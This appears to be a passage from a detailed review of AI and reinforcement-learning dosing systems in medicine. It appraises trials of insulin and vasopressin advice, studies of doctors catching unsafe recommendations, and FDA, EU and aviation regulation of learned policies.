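According to the abstract, doctors rejected 92% of unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases in which they only asked for help and did not stop the dose. Without those cases it is 83%. Doctors would therefore have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses through, about six of them without asking for help. Unsafe advice also changed vasopressor prescriptions eight times as much as safe advice did, so a doctor can reject a dose as dangerous and still prescribe something closer to it than they otherwise would have.

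Colleagues had less influence. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, went from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it.

On a real ward, unsafe advice should be much rarer than one case in three, so most of the advice doctors stopped would be safe, as with a run-time guard. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the experiment, they would let through about two of the 10 unsafe ones and stop about 287 of the 990 safe ones. They might also become less watchful after weeks of safe advice. The unsafe doses in the experiment were extreme, so doctors would probably miss a larger share of subtler errors.

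Explanations are supposed to help doctors spot bad advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tested this with eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. The screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the predicted change in mortality and the past cases that had most influenced the advice. Doctors' eyes settled on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Doctors did not clearly look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, though 19 doctors are too few to rule out a difference. Doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it, so a satisfaction survey is a poor test of whether explanations work.

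### First trials in patients

Wang and colleagues next connected RL-DITR to a hospital's computer system and asked endocrinologists to review 40 of its plans at the bedside. In a repeat review at least two weeks later, the doctors adopted 77.5% of the plans, more than in the first review. The study used one version of the software throughout, so the rise probably reflects doctors getting used to the system rather than better doses.

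Sixteen patients then received RL-DITR's doses for up to five days in a single-arm trial, meaning there was no comparison group. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject them. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
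| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The trial met its target for lowering glucose, but ordinary care might have done the same. The patients were admitted because their diabetes was poorly controlled, and they ate standard hospital meals during the trial. Glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L under RL-DITR. When deciding how many patients to enrol, Wang and colleagues had assumed that doctors' usual insulin adjustments would lower it by the same amount.

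No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the trial defined as glucose below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode requiring another person's help. Sixteen patients provide only weak evidence of safety. If each patient has a probability p of a severe episode, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)¹⁶

If the true rate of severe episodes were about 17%, a trial of this size would have a 5% chance of seeing none, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. At a true rate of 10%, the chance of seeing none would be 19%. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take 299 patients without an episode. Even then, the limit would apply only to doses that doctors had checked, and the doctors may have rejected the most dangerous ones.

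The propofol controller that Moore and colleagues tested in volunteers in 2014 was more autonomous because it was a closed-loop system, which measures the drug's effect and adjusts the infusion without waiting for a person. However, the volunteers were not having operations, and surgical pain can change how much anaesthetic a patient needs. They may also have differed from the people in the published studies used for comparison, which could account for some of the controller's apparent advantage. Neither this study nor the RL-DITR trial can show that a learned policy is better than usual care.

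### Randomised trials

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an insulin adviser called iNCDSS in 149 patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China. For five days, 75 patients received doses based on the system's advice, which doctors reviewed each morning, and 74 received doses chosen by senior endocrinologists. Patients did not know which group they were in. A sensor recorded their glucose, but the doctors did not use its readings to choose doses.

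Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. After adjustment, the difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the system is not worse than the doctors by more than a preset margin, in this case 6 percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. The interval rules out a loss that large, so the system was non-inferior. The interval also includes zero, so the trial does not show that the system was better.

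The trial set no such margin for low glucose. The share of time spent between 54 and 70 mg/dL was 0.2 percentage points higher with iNCDSS, and the interval includes increases of up to 1.8 points, or 26 minutes a day. Neither group had a severe episode, but with 75 patients in the iNCDSS group, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. The eight they rejected still matter, because a single bad insulin dose can cause serious harm. The comparison group received unusually expert care, from endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience. The system might have a larger advantage on a general ward, where doctors know less about insulin, but the patients there would also be sicker. The trial excluded people having surgery and those with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease.

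#### Was the insulin system reinforcement learning?

The trial should not count as evidence for RL. Ying and colleagues describe iNCDSS as AI and machine learning, but never as reinforcement learning. iNCDSS is easy to confuse with RL-DITR because both come from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai and several researchers worked on both. However, the trial paper cites a different study for the iNCDSS algorithm and does not cite the RL-DITR paper. Recruitment also began in October 2021, a month before Wang and colleagues started using RL-DITR in the hospital's computer system. The two systems may share some components, but the trial paper does not establish this.

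*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, also calls iNCDSS machine learning and warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different methods. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* tests one such method, which recommends weekly changes to insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes. In 84 adults over 12 weeks, it lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, by 0.40 percentage points more than a standard dose calculator did (95% interval 0.05 to 0.75). The trial sets a useful standard for RL developers because it showed a benefit over a comparison group and lasted much longer than five days, though its result is not evidence about RL.

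*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards*, a registry entry from Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital, describes another Shanghai trial, which is randomised and has a planned 140 patients. It would show whether AI dosing advice helps outside specialist wards. This entry also leaves the method unclear, because its term "AI-assisted dose adjustment model" could mean RL or many other methods.

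#### Automated oxygen

A trial published in August 2026 found a much larger effect. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 300 patients at four US hospitals to receive oxygen from an automated device or from staff who adjusted it by hand. Patients on the device spent 85% of the time in their target oxygen range, compared with 63% for the others, a difference of more than five hours a day. The device group also spent less time with too little oxygen and less time with too much.

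HealthDay calls the device AI but does not identify the kind of controller, so this trial cannot count as evidence for RL either. The device monitors oxygen continuously and adjusts the flow in real time. A fixed rule could do that by raising the flow when oxygen is below the target and lowering it when oxygen is above. Continuous adjustment may explain much of the benefit, because staff can adjust each patient's oxygen only now and then. The system in the insulin trial did not have this advantage, because both groups received injections and it updated its advice once a day.

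Oxygen is also easier to automate than insulin. A finger sensor shows the effect of a change within minutes and the device can quickly reverse a mistake, while injected insulin keeps working for hours. Time in range is an intermediate measure in both trials, and neither result shows that patients recovered faster or lived longer.

#### Where RL dosing stands

RL for insulin dosing remains mostly experimental. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* describes RL methods for choosing doses around meals and exercise as emerging research tools, not an established part of automated insulin delivery. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* covers RL systems that don't require patients to announce meals, including one tested on virtual patients.

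A sepsis trial designed to show fewer deaths would have to be far larger than any of these. Imperial College London estimates that the AI Clinician could reduce deaths from sepsis by 10% in relative terms. If 20% of patients die under usual care, 18% would die with the system. A trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. XP2 has 64 participants, so it can only test whether such a trial is practical.

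## Comparing predicted benefit with randomised trials in septic shock

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial large enough to show whether a learned sepsis policy saves lives. But two large randomised trials from 2026 tested treatment changes similar to those in learned policies. The closer match tested starting vasopressin early. Doctors add this hormone to norepinephrine in septic shock, when sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. In hospital records, patients did better when their doctors' decisions matched a learned rule that tends to start vasopressin early. The trial found no clear benefit from starting early, but it didn't use the rule.

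### The OVISS rule

Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine is not enough, but do not say at what dose, and practice varies widely. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used RL to learn when to start it.

The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Each stay covers up to 120 hours in one-hour steps. At each step, the rule either starts vasopressin or waits. It doesn't determine the dose or when to stop. The reward uses the same points as the vasopressor reward of Zou and colleagues described earlier, so it also sometimes scores a slow death above a quick recovery.

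| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score (organ failure) | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Weighted importance sampling estimated that the rule's value was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated gain was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The gain for the mortality part of the reward was 29 points, more than the 20-point penalty for a death. That part must therefore include the hourly points for being alive or use a different scale, and in either case the gain is not a number of lives saved.

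The published counts also suggest that few patients received the rule's treatment throughout. Both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin in 2,362 patients, but they started it in the same hour in only 338 of them (14%). If all 2,362 were in the other hospitals, as seems likely, there were about 509 more patients in whom neither the rule nor the doctors started it. Treatment would then have matched the rule throughout in roughly 850 of 10,217 patients (8%).

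The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, also faults the learning method for not penalising actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, and the evaluation for giving least weight to cases where the rule and the doctors differed. Those are probably the difficult cases, where advice would matter most.

#### The association with mortality

The best-known result comes from a separate analysis in which the researchers recorded, for each hour, whether the doctor's decision matched the rule's. They then compared the odds of death in hospital, adjusting for differences between patients and for changes in their condition. The odds were lower when the decisions matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

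CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* described this as 19% lower odds than with usual care. But the figure compares following the rule with not following it, and clinicians giving usual care already follow the rule in some cases. Even if the association were entirely causal, switching a hospital from usual care to the rule would lower the odds of death by less than 19%.

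Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated an E-value, the sensitivity measure from Rhee's stroke study. The common method for a frequent outcome converts the odds ratio to an approximate risk ratio, RR, by taking its square root and inverting it, so RR = 1/√0.81 = 1.11. Then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) ≈ 1.46

A factor associated with both following the rule and surviving, each by a risk ratio of 1.46, could therefore account for the whole association. The same formula gives 1.27 for the weaker end of the interval, 0.91. The data did not include the source of infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. Both can affect survival.

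The association also weakened when the researchers changed the analysis.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Pennsylvania hospitals, with hospital and unit characteristics added | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not significant |

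None of these results contradicts the main one, but a doctor has no reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour steps, and the evidence of benefit should not depend on that choice.

The researchers compared the learned rule with three simple ones. Following any of the simple rules was associated with higher mortality than the doctors' own decisions, but all three start treatment late or in very sick patients. One requires a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, and another requires a delay of at least 12 hours. A fixed threshold of about 0.2, close to the learned rule's median, would be a fairer comparison.

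As a check for bias, the researchers also tested a simple early rule that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock begins. They expected no association with mortality and found none (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This result is reassuring about bias only if starting at two hours really makes no difference to mortality. The learned rule starts at a median of four hours, so if early vasopressin saves lives in general, the two-hour rule should have shown some of the benefit.

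Some readers still turned the learned rule into a fixed threshold. UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching resource for emergency doctors, for example, advised considering vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 0.2, but noted that a strong recommendation needed more evidence.

### The VASSPR trial

VASSPR compared two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin. The trial began enrolling in February 2024, a year before OVISS appeared, so it was not an attempt to confirm the learned rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until they reached 0.4. The policy each hospital used first was randomly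 assigned.

Every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock joined the trial. The ordering software made the month's threshold the default, and nurses started vasopressin when the patient reached it. Doctors could choose another threshold or withhold the drug. The researchers analysed patients by the policy in force when they first qualified, regardless of the treatment they later received.

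HealthDay (2026) reported the results in October, after they appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The trial had 3,959 patients.

| | Threshold of 0.1 | Threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Received vasopressin, among patients more likely to be treated differently | 68.0% | 42.7% |
| Median peak dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Died within 28 days | 31.8% | 33.0% |

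If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the 1.2-point difference in mortality runs from roughly 4.1 points in favour of the lower threshold to 1.7 points against it. Allowing for how patients were grouped by hospital and month would widen it slightly.

Patients in both groups had a median of 29 days free of kidney replacement therapy. In OVISS, following the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing this treatment (odds ratio 0.47). The two results are hard to compare because the median changes little when most patients never need the treatment.

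Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding an expensive drug, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis*. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common with the early policy.

VASSPR did not test the learned rule. The rule also uses the time since shock began, organ failure and lactate, so two patients on the same norepinephrine dose can receive different advice. A quarter of its recommended starts came at doses of 0.08 or lower, below VASSPR's lower threshold, and another quarter came at 0.45 or higher, above its higher one.

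The trial does test a simpler idea that many readers took from OVISS, that earlier vasopressin is better for patients in general. Its two groups started at median doses of 0.14 and 0.34, a slightly wider gap than between the learned rule and the doctors (0.20 and 0.37).

### How large a difference to expect

VASSPR seems to contradict OVISS. Mortality under the higher threshold in VASSPR was 33.0%, or odds of 0.493. Multiplying these odds by the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 gives 0.399, or a mortality of 28.5%. If the OVISS association were causal and applied to everyone in the trial, mortality should have fallen by 4.5 percentage points, but it fell by 1.2.

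However, the lower threshold changed treatment for only some patients. If a further 25% of patients received vasopressin because of it, and only they benefited, the expected difference is 0.25 × 4.5, or about 1.1 points, which is almost exactly what the trial found.

This calculation is too simple in two ways. The 68.0% and 42.7% apply only to patients likely to be treated differently, presumably those whose vasopressor dose reached 0.1. When planning the trial, Peltan and colleagues expected these patients to make up about 70% of the total and have a mortality of 40%. On those figures, the lower threshold added vasopressin for about 18% of all patients, and an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower mortality in that 18% by 4.9 points. The expected difference across the trial would then be about 0.9 points.

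The other problem has the opposite effect, because many patients who would have received vasopressin under either policy got it earlier under the lower threshold. If everyone who received it under the lower threshold, about 48% of all patients, gained the full benefit, the expected difference would be 2.4 points.

The last column of the table gives the likelihood of the observed 1.2-point difference under each assumption, divided by its likelihood if early vasopressin has no effect.

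| Who gets the full OVISS benefit | Expected fall in mortality | Likelihood compared with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient in the trial | 4.5 points | 0.12 |
| Everyone given vasopressin under the lower threshold | 2.4 points | 1.0 |
| A further 25% of all patients | 1.1 points | 1.4 |
| Only the additional patients given vasopressin | 0.9 points | 1.4 |

The trial is therefore good evidence against a 4.5-point fall across all patients, but it can hardly distinguish a diluted benefit of 0.9 points from no benefit. A trial of this size would have only about a 9% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference were 0.9 points. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take more than 40,000 patients in each group.

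These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the OVISS odds ratio reflects cause and effect, that starting at a fixed threshold is equivalent to following the learned rule, and that an odds ratio for deaths in hospital, calculated from hourly decisions, also applies to deaths within 28 days. If the odds ratio behaves like a ratio of death rates over time, as such hourly estimates often do, the undiluted fall would be 5.3 points instead of 4.5.

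Dilution matters less to a hospital choosing between thresholds, because VASSPR measured what happens when a hospital adopts a policy and its doctors follow it as far as they see fit, as they would in practice. The chance that a drug might help a few patients if staff used it perfectly is a weak reason to change the threshold.

### Why the records and the trial might differ

Confounding could have produced the whole OVISS association, though the direction of the bias is hard to predict. Confounding by severity, as in the earlier sepsis examples, would make an early-start rule look worse than it is. But doctors who start vasopressin early may also watch their patients more closely, as Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge, and that would make the rule look better. Doctors may also withhold vasopressin from patients who are already dying, which would make failing to follow the rule look more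 dangerous than it is.

Following a hospital's ordinary protocol can have an even stronger association with lower mortality. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors had followed the protocol and 52.6% when they had not. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high when doctors had not followed it (95% interval 1.08 to 4.85).

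The published percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients in the group that followed the protocol received no vasopressin and never reached 0.25. Their doctors complied because the patients did not become sick enough to need the drug. In the other group, 38 of 57 patients had reached 0.25 without receiving vasopressin. De Nadal adjusted for organ failure and vasopressor dose but warns that confounding may remain.

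Alternatively, early vasopressin may help some patients and harm others. Suppose it lowers mortality by 4 percentage points in half of patients and raises it by 4 points in the other half. A trial comparing early with late treatment for everyone would find no difference, but a rule that always chose the better timing for each patient would save 2 more lives per 100 patients than either policy. The slightly higher rate of cardiogenic shock in VASSPR makes harm in some patients plausible.

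Earlier trials give this idea limited support. In VASST, adding vasopressin to norepinephrine seemed to help only patients with less severe shock, but the evidence that the effect differed by severity was weak (p = 0.10). Medscape's *Vasopressin May Promote Lower Mortality in Septic Shock* describes another trial, then published only as an abstract, in 387 patients on low doses of norepinephrine, of whom 34.0% died with vasopressin and 42.3% without it. If the benefit is in milder shock, though, VASSPR's lower threshold should have captured much of it.

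The learned rule also gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so any advantage over treating everyone would have to come mainly from timing. Its timing varies a lot, but the records cannot establish whether it varies in the right way.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the OVISS odds ratio on its own, because the interval ends well short of 1. It becomes more plausible when the result depends on the step length and reward weights, because each reasonable choice of these is another opportunity to get a favourable result. Chance could also have affected the trial, where a true benefit of 3 points could easily have appeared as 1.2.

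Confounding, perhaps with a small real benefit, seems the most likely explanation for the association. The association was modest, it weakened under reasonable changes to the analysis, and the same records showed no benefit from starting vasopressin in everyone at two hours. Dilution can explain why the trial did not find a benefit, but it is not evidence that one exists.

### A trial that could settle it

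An inexpensive first step would be to run the learned rule on VASSPR's records, which Peltan and colleagues planned to make available on request in anonymised form. For each patient, researchers could calculate whether the rule would start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose first reached 0.1. If the rule is right, the lower threshold should reduce deaths among patients the rule would treat at that point, with little or no benefit for those it would treat later or not at all.

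The order of the hospitals' policies was random, so severity of illness should not bias this comparison. The researchers would have to sort patients using only measurements from before the two policies diverged, because early vasopressin changes blood pressure, lactate and the rule's later advice. They would also need the rule's code. The Bottom Line notes that the OVISS data-sharing statement lists the data as unavailable, so outsiders may not be able to get the code either.

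VASSPR is too small for this analysis to be conclusive, so a new trial would still be necessary. It could have three groups, treated according to the learned rule, a fixed threshold and usual care. Comparing the learned rule with usual care would show whether the rule saves lives, without the confounding in the records. Comparing it with the fixed threshold would show whether tailoring the timing to each patient adds anything. The software should also calculate the rule's advice for patients in the other two groups, without showing it to clinicians, so that researchers can see how much treatment differed.

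The trial size needed depends heavily on that difference. The table is based on assumptions of 33% mortality in the comparison group, a 4.5-percentage-point benefit for each patient whose treatment changes, and 80% power.

| Share of patients whose treatment changes | Expected fall in mortality | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 points | About 1,650 |
| 60% | 2.7 points | About 4,650 |
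| 25% | 1.1 points | About 27,000 |

Randomising patients only when the rule and the comparison policy disagree would make the trial much smaller. Suppose the rule and a fixed threshold give the same advice for half of patients, and following the rule saves 4 lives per 100 in the other half. A trial that enrolled everyone would have to detect an average difference of 2 percentage points in mortality, which would take about 8,500 patients per group. A trial that enrolled only patients with conflicting advice would need about 2,100 per group. The software would monitor each patient on norepinephrine and, at the first disagreement, randomise them either to start vasopressin immediately or to wait for the threshold.

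A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic already uses a similar system. According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, software in the electronic record randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin based on their norepinephrine dose. The pilot plans to enrol about 300 patients, mainly to show that the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at clearly different norepinephrine doses. Researchers could replace the fixed dose with a learned rule, and should repeat that test before paying for a trial of thousands of patients.

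Doctors would still need to be free to refuse the advice, so investigators should record each refusal and the reason. Many refusals would dilute the result, as in VASSPR, but they might also show that the rule recommends vasopressin for patients who should not have it. In de Nadal's study, new atrial fibrillation occurred in 47.4% of the 19 patients who received vasopressin before the threshold and 13.2% of those who reached the threshold without it. The first group is small, but the difference is a reason to count heart rhythm problems as well as deaths.

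### Fluids and the AI Clinician

A similar comparison is possible for the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues reported that, on average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In June 2026, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues published ARISE FLUIDS, a randomised trial of a broadly similar change. It enrolled patients with septic shock in emergency departments at 51 sites in three countries, and the analysis included 963 of these patients.

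All the patients had received at least a litre of fluid and still had low blood pressure. Doctors then either stopped giving large amounts of fluid and began a vasopressor immediately, or gave more fluid first and added a vasopressor if necessary. They followed the assigned approach for 6 to 24 hours.

| | Less fluid, early vasopressor | More fluid, later vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in the first 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
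| Received a vasopressor in the first 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, to day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died within 28 days | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Died within 90 days | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid on the lungs | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The difference in days alive and out of hospital was zero, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 2.7. But the trial counted a death as zero days, and fewer than one patient in six died, so a modest difference in deaths would barely change the median. In a comment on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, a clinician objects that this measure hides the higher mortality in the early-vasopressor group. The objection to the measure is fair, but the higher mortality could be due to chance, since the intervals for the relative risk of death include 1 at both 28 days (1.29, 0.91 to 1.85) and 90 days (1.14, 0.85 to 1.54).

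The 90-day interval runs from about 2 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 8 more, so it includes the 10% relative reduction that Imperial College London hopes the AI Clinician will achieve. The 28-day interval just excludes a reduction that large. Peake and colleagues note that CLOVERS, an earlier trial of restricting fluid in sepsis, also found no reduction in deaths.

ARISE FLUIDS did not test the AI Clinician, just as VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule. The trial applied one approach to each group for at most a day, beginning in the emergency department. The AI Clinician gives new advice every four hours in intensive care and would recommend more fluid for some patients. Its developers could still be right about individual patients even if less fluid and more vasopressor is no better on average. But ARISE FLUIDS does not support the general preference for that approach that the system learned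 from its records, and anyone proposing to use the system should explain which patients should be treated differently from the average and why. EVIS, a British trial of early vasopressors, was still running when the results came out, according to the St Emlyn's emergency medicine blog post *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*.

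## Approval, updates and monitoring in use

A policy that did well in a trial would still need a regulator's approval before most hospitals or operators could use it, and someone would then have to check that it kept working. Few regulatory texts mention RL, because regulators mostly look at what a system does and how far a person can check it.

### When dosing advice counts as a medical device

US law exempts some advice software from regulation as a medical device. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

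1. It does not process medical images, or signals or patterns from a sensor or laboratory instrument.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without directing the professional's judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis of each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

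A policy that recommends hourly insulin rates would fail the third condition because it gives a specific dose, and probably the fourth because the nurse has little time to review it. It may also fail the first, since the FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern. The AI Clinician would probably fail for similar reasons. By contrast, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and lists several options for intravenous fluid can be exempt.

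Warfarin advice comes closer to meeting the conditions, because INR tests are often weeks apart and the doctor has time to think. Software that recommends a single dose still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Doctors often disagree about warfarin doses, so a developer would find it hard to argue that only one dose is appropriate and might do better to offer a ranked list. The developer would also have to describe the method, data and validation results in plain language and tell the doctor about missing inputs.

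The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to count urgency against software under the third condition and now does so only under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". A developer whose policy advises on a dose due in six hours would have to ask the FDA whether the term applies.

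### Devices that adjust treatment themselves

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically, including insulin systems and pumps that control blood pressure. The FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning in it and asks developers to discuss their design and test plan with the agency. It also expects them to describe the model, its training and how the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device. An RL controller could therefore be approved, but its developer has no settled list of tests to follow.

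Several of the FDA's general points apply directly to RL. If a sensor disconnects, a device might continue at a preset rate and alert the staff. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the staff to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, a policy that uses the previous dose as an input would start from the wrong state. The FDA also warns about rules tested with hourly adjustments and then built into a device that adjusts more often. A policy trained with one time step and used with another has the same problem.

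A controller that keeps a vital sign on target can also mask a patient's decline. Suppose it raises norepinephrine from 0.1 to 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute to keep mean blood pressure at 65 mmHg. The pressure alarm never sounds, although the patient is much sicker. The screen should therefore show the dose and its trend as well as the pressure.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

A developer who retrains a policy would normally need new FDA permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan removes this requirement for changes the FDA has already reviewed. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the plan's three parts, which the developer of an insulin policy might fill in as follows.

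| Part of the plan | Example for an insulin policy |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain once a year on new records, with the same inputs, dose limits and kind of patient |
| Modification protocol | How the team selects records, retrains, tests and installs the policy, with pass marks fixed beforehand |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together |

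If the retrained policy meets every pass mark, the developer can release it without a new submission. The plan does not cover the release if the policy misses a pass mark or the developer wants to extend its use to children.

The FDA wants the impact assessment to compare each changed version with the original, which prevents small declines from accumulating. If each yearly version were compared only with its predecessor and allowed to add 0.2 percentage points to the time patients spend with low glucose, five updates could add one percentage point.

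Acceptance criteria are harder to set for a dosing policy than for software that reads scans, because a team can test new scan-reading software on stored images with known diagnoses, while a new dosing policy's score depends on off-policy evaluation or a simulator.

Plans can also cover a policy that updates itself. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) describes a range from periodic updates of mostly fixed devices to continuous updates. FDA officials regard automatic changes as more complex and advise setting clear limits on them. When the guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the US market were still "locked", meaning they did not change in use. An RL policy that kept exploring would be trying out doses on patients, which an ethics committee would probably treat as research.

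### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts software that informs treatment decisions in a higher risk class when an error could cause serious harm or death. An outside body would therefore have to assess software that advises on insulin or vasopressors before it could be sold.

The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that need such an assessment, but these requirements do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to CMS, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. They could change before then, because Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed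 as high risk* (2026) explains that the European Commission has proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

The AI Act allows systems to keep learning after sale, but developers must limit the risk that a system's own outputs will bias its later learning. Changes that the developer specified and assessed at the start do not require a new assessment, which is similar to how an FDA change plan works.

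| Text | Policies learned by RL | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| FDA on decision support | Left open: the conditions concern the advice, not the training | No specific advice |
| FDA on closed-loop control | Left open: developers should consult the agency | No specific advice |
| FDA on change plans | Covered, as AI | Covered, within agreed limits |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Covered, as software | Significant changes need assessment |
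| EU AI Act | Covered, as machine learning | Covered |

### Aviation rules for an abort policy

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that it sorts AI into levels by how much it does without a person. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone's abort policy would be Level 1 if it advised a remote pilot, Level 2 if it started the return while the pilot could overrule it, and Level 3 if nobody was supervising the flight.

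EASA's formal rulemaking does not yet cover RL. Its November 2025 proposal covers supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) at Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA intends to add RL later and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA's guidance is further ahead. In June 2026, the agency released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). An applicant with a learned abort policy can use the draft to prepare, but there is no finished rule to show compliance with yet.

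EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system must not do, how it behaves in abnormal conditions and whether the human role is realistic. It warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. This matters for aborts. Suppose one pilot supervises 20 drones and each abort decision is useful only within 30 seconds of an alarm. If three drones raise alarms together and each takes 20 seconds to assess, the pilot will reach the third too late.

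The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is trained before use and then stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. Engineers can test a fixed policy before release, but their results may not apply to a policy that later changes in flight. The roadmap gives principles and a plan of work but does not set tests for an RL policy to pass.

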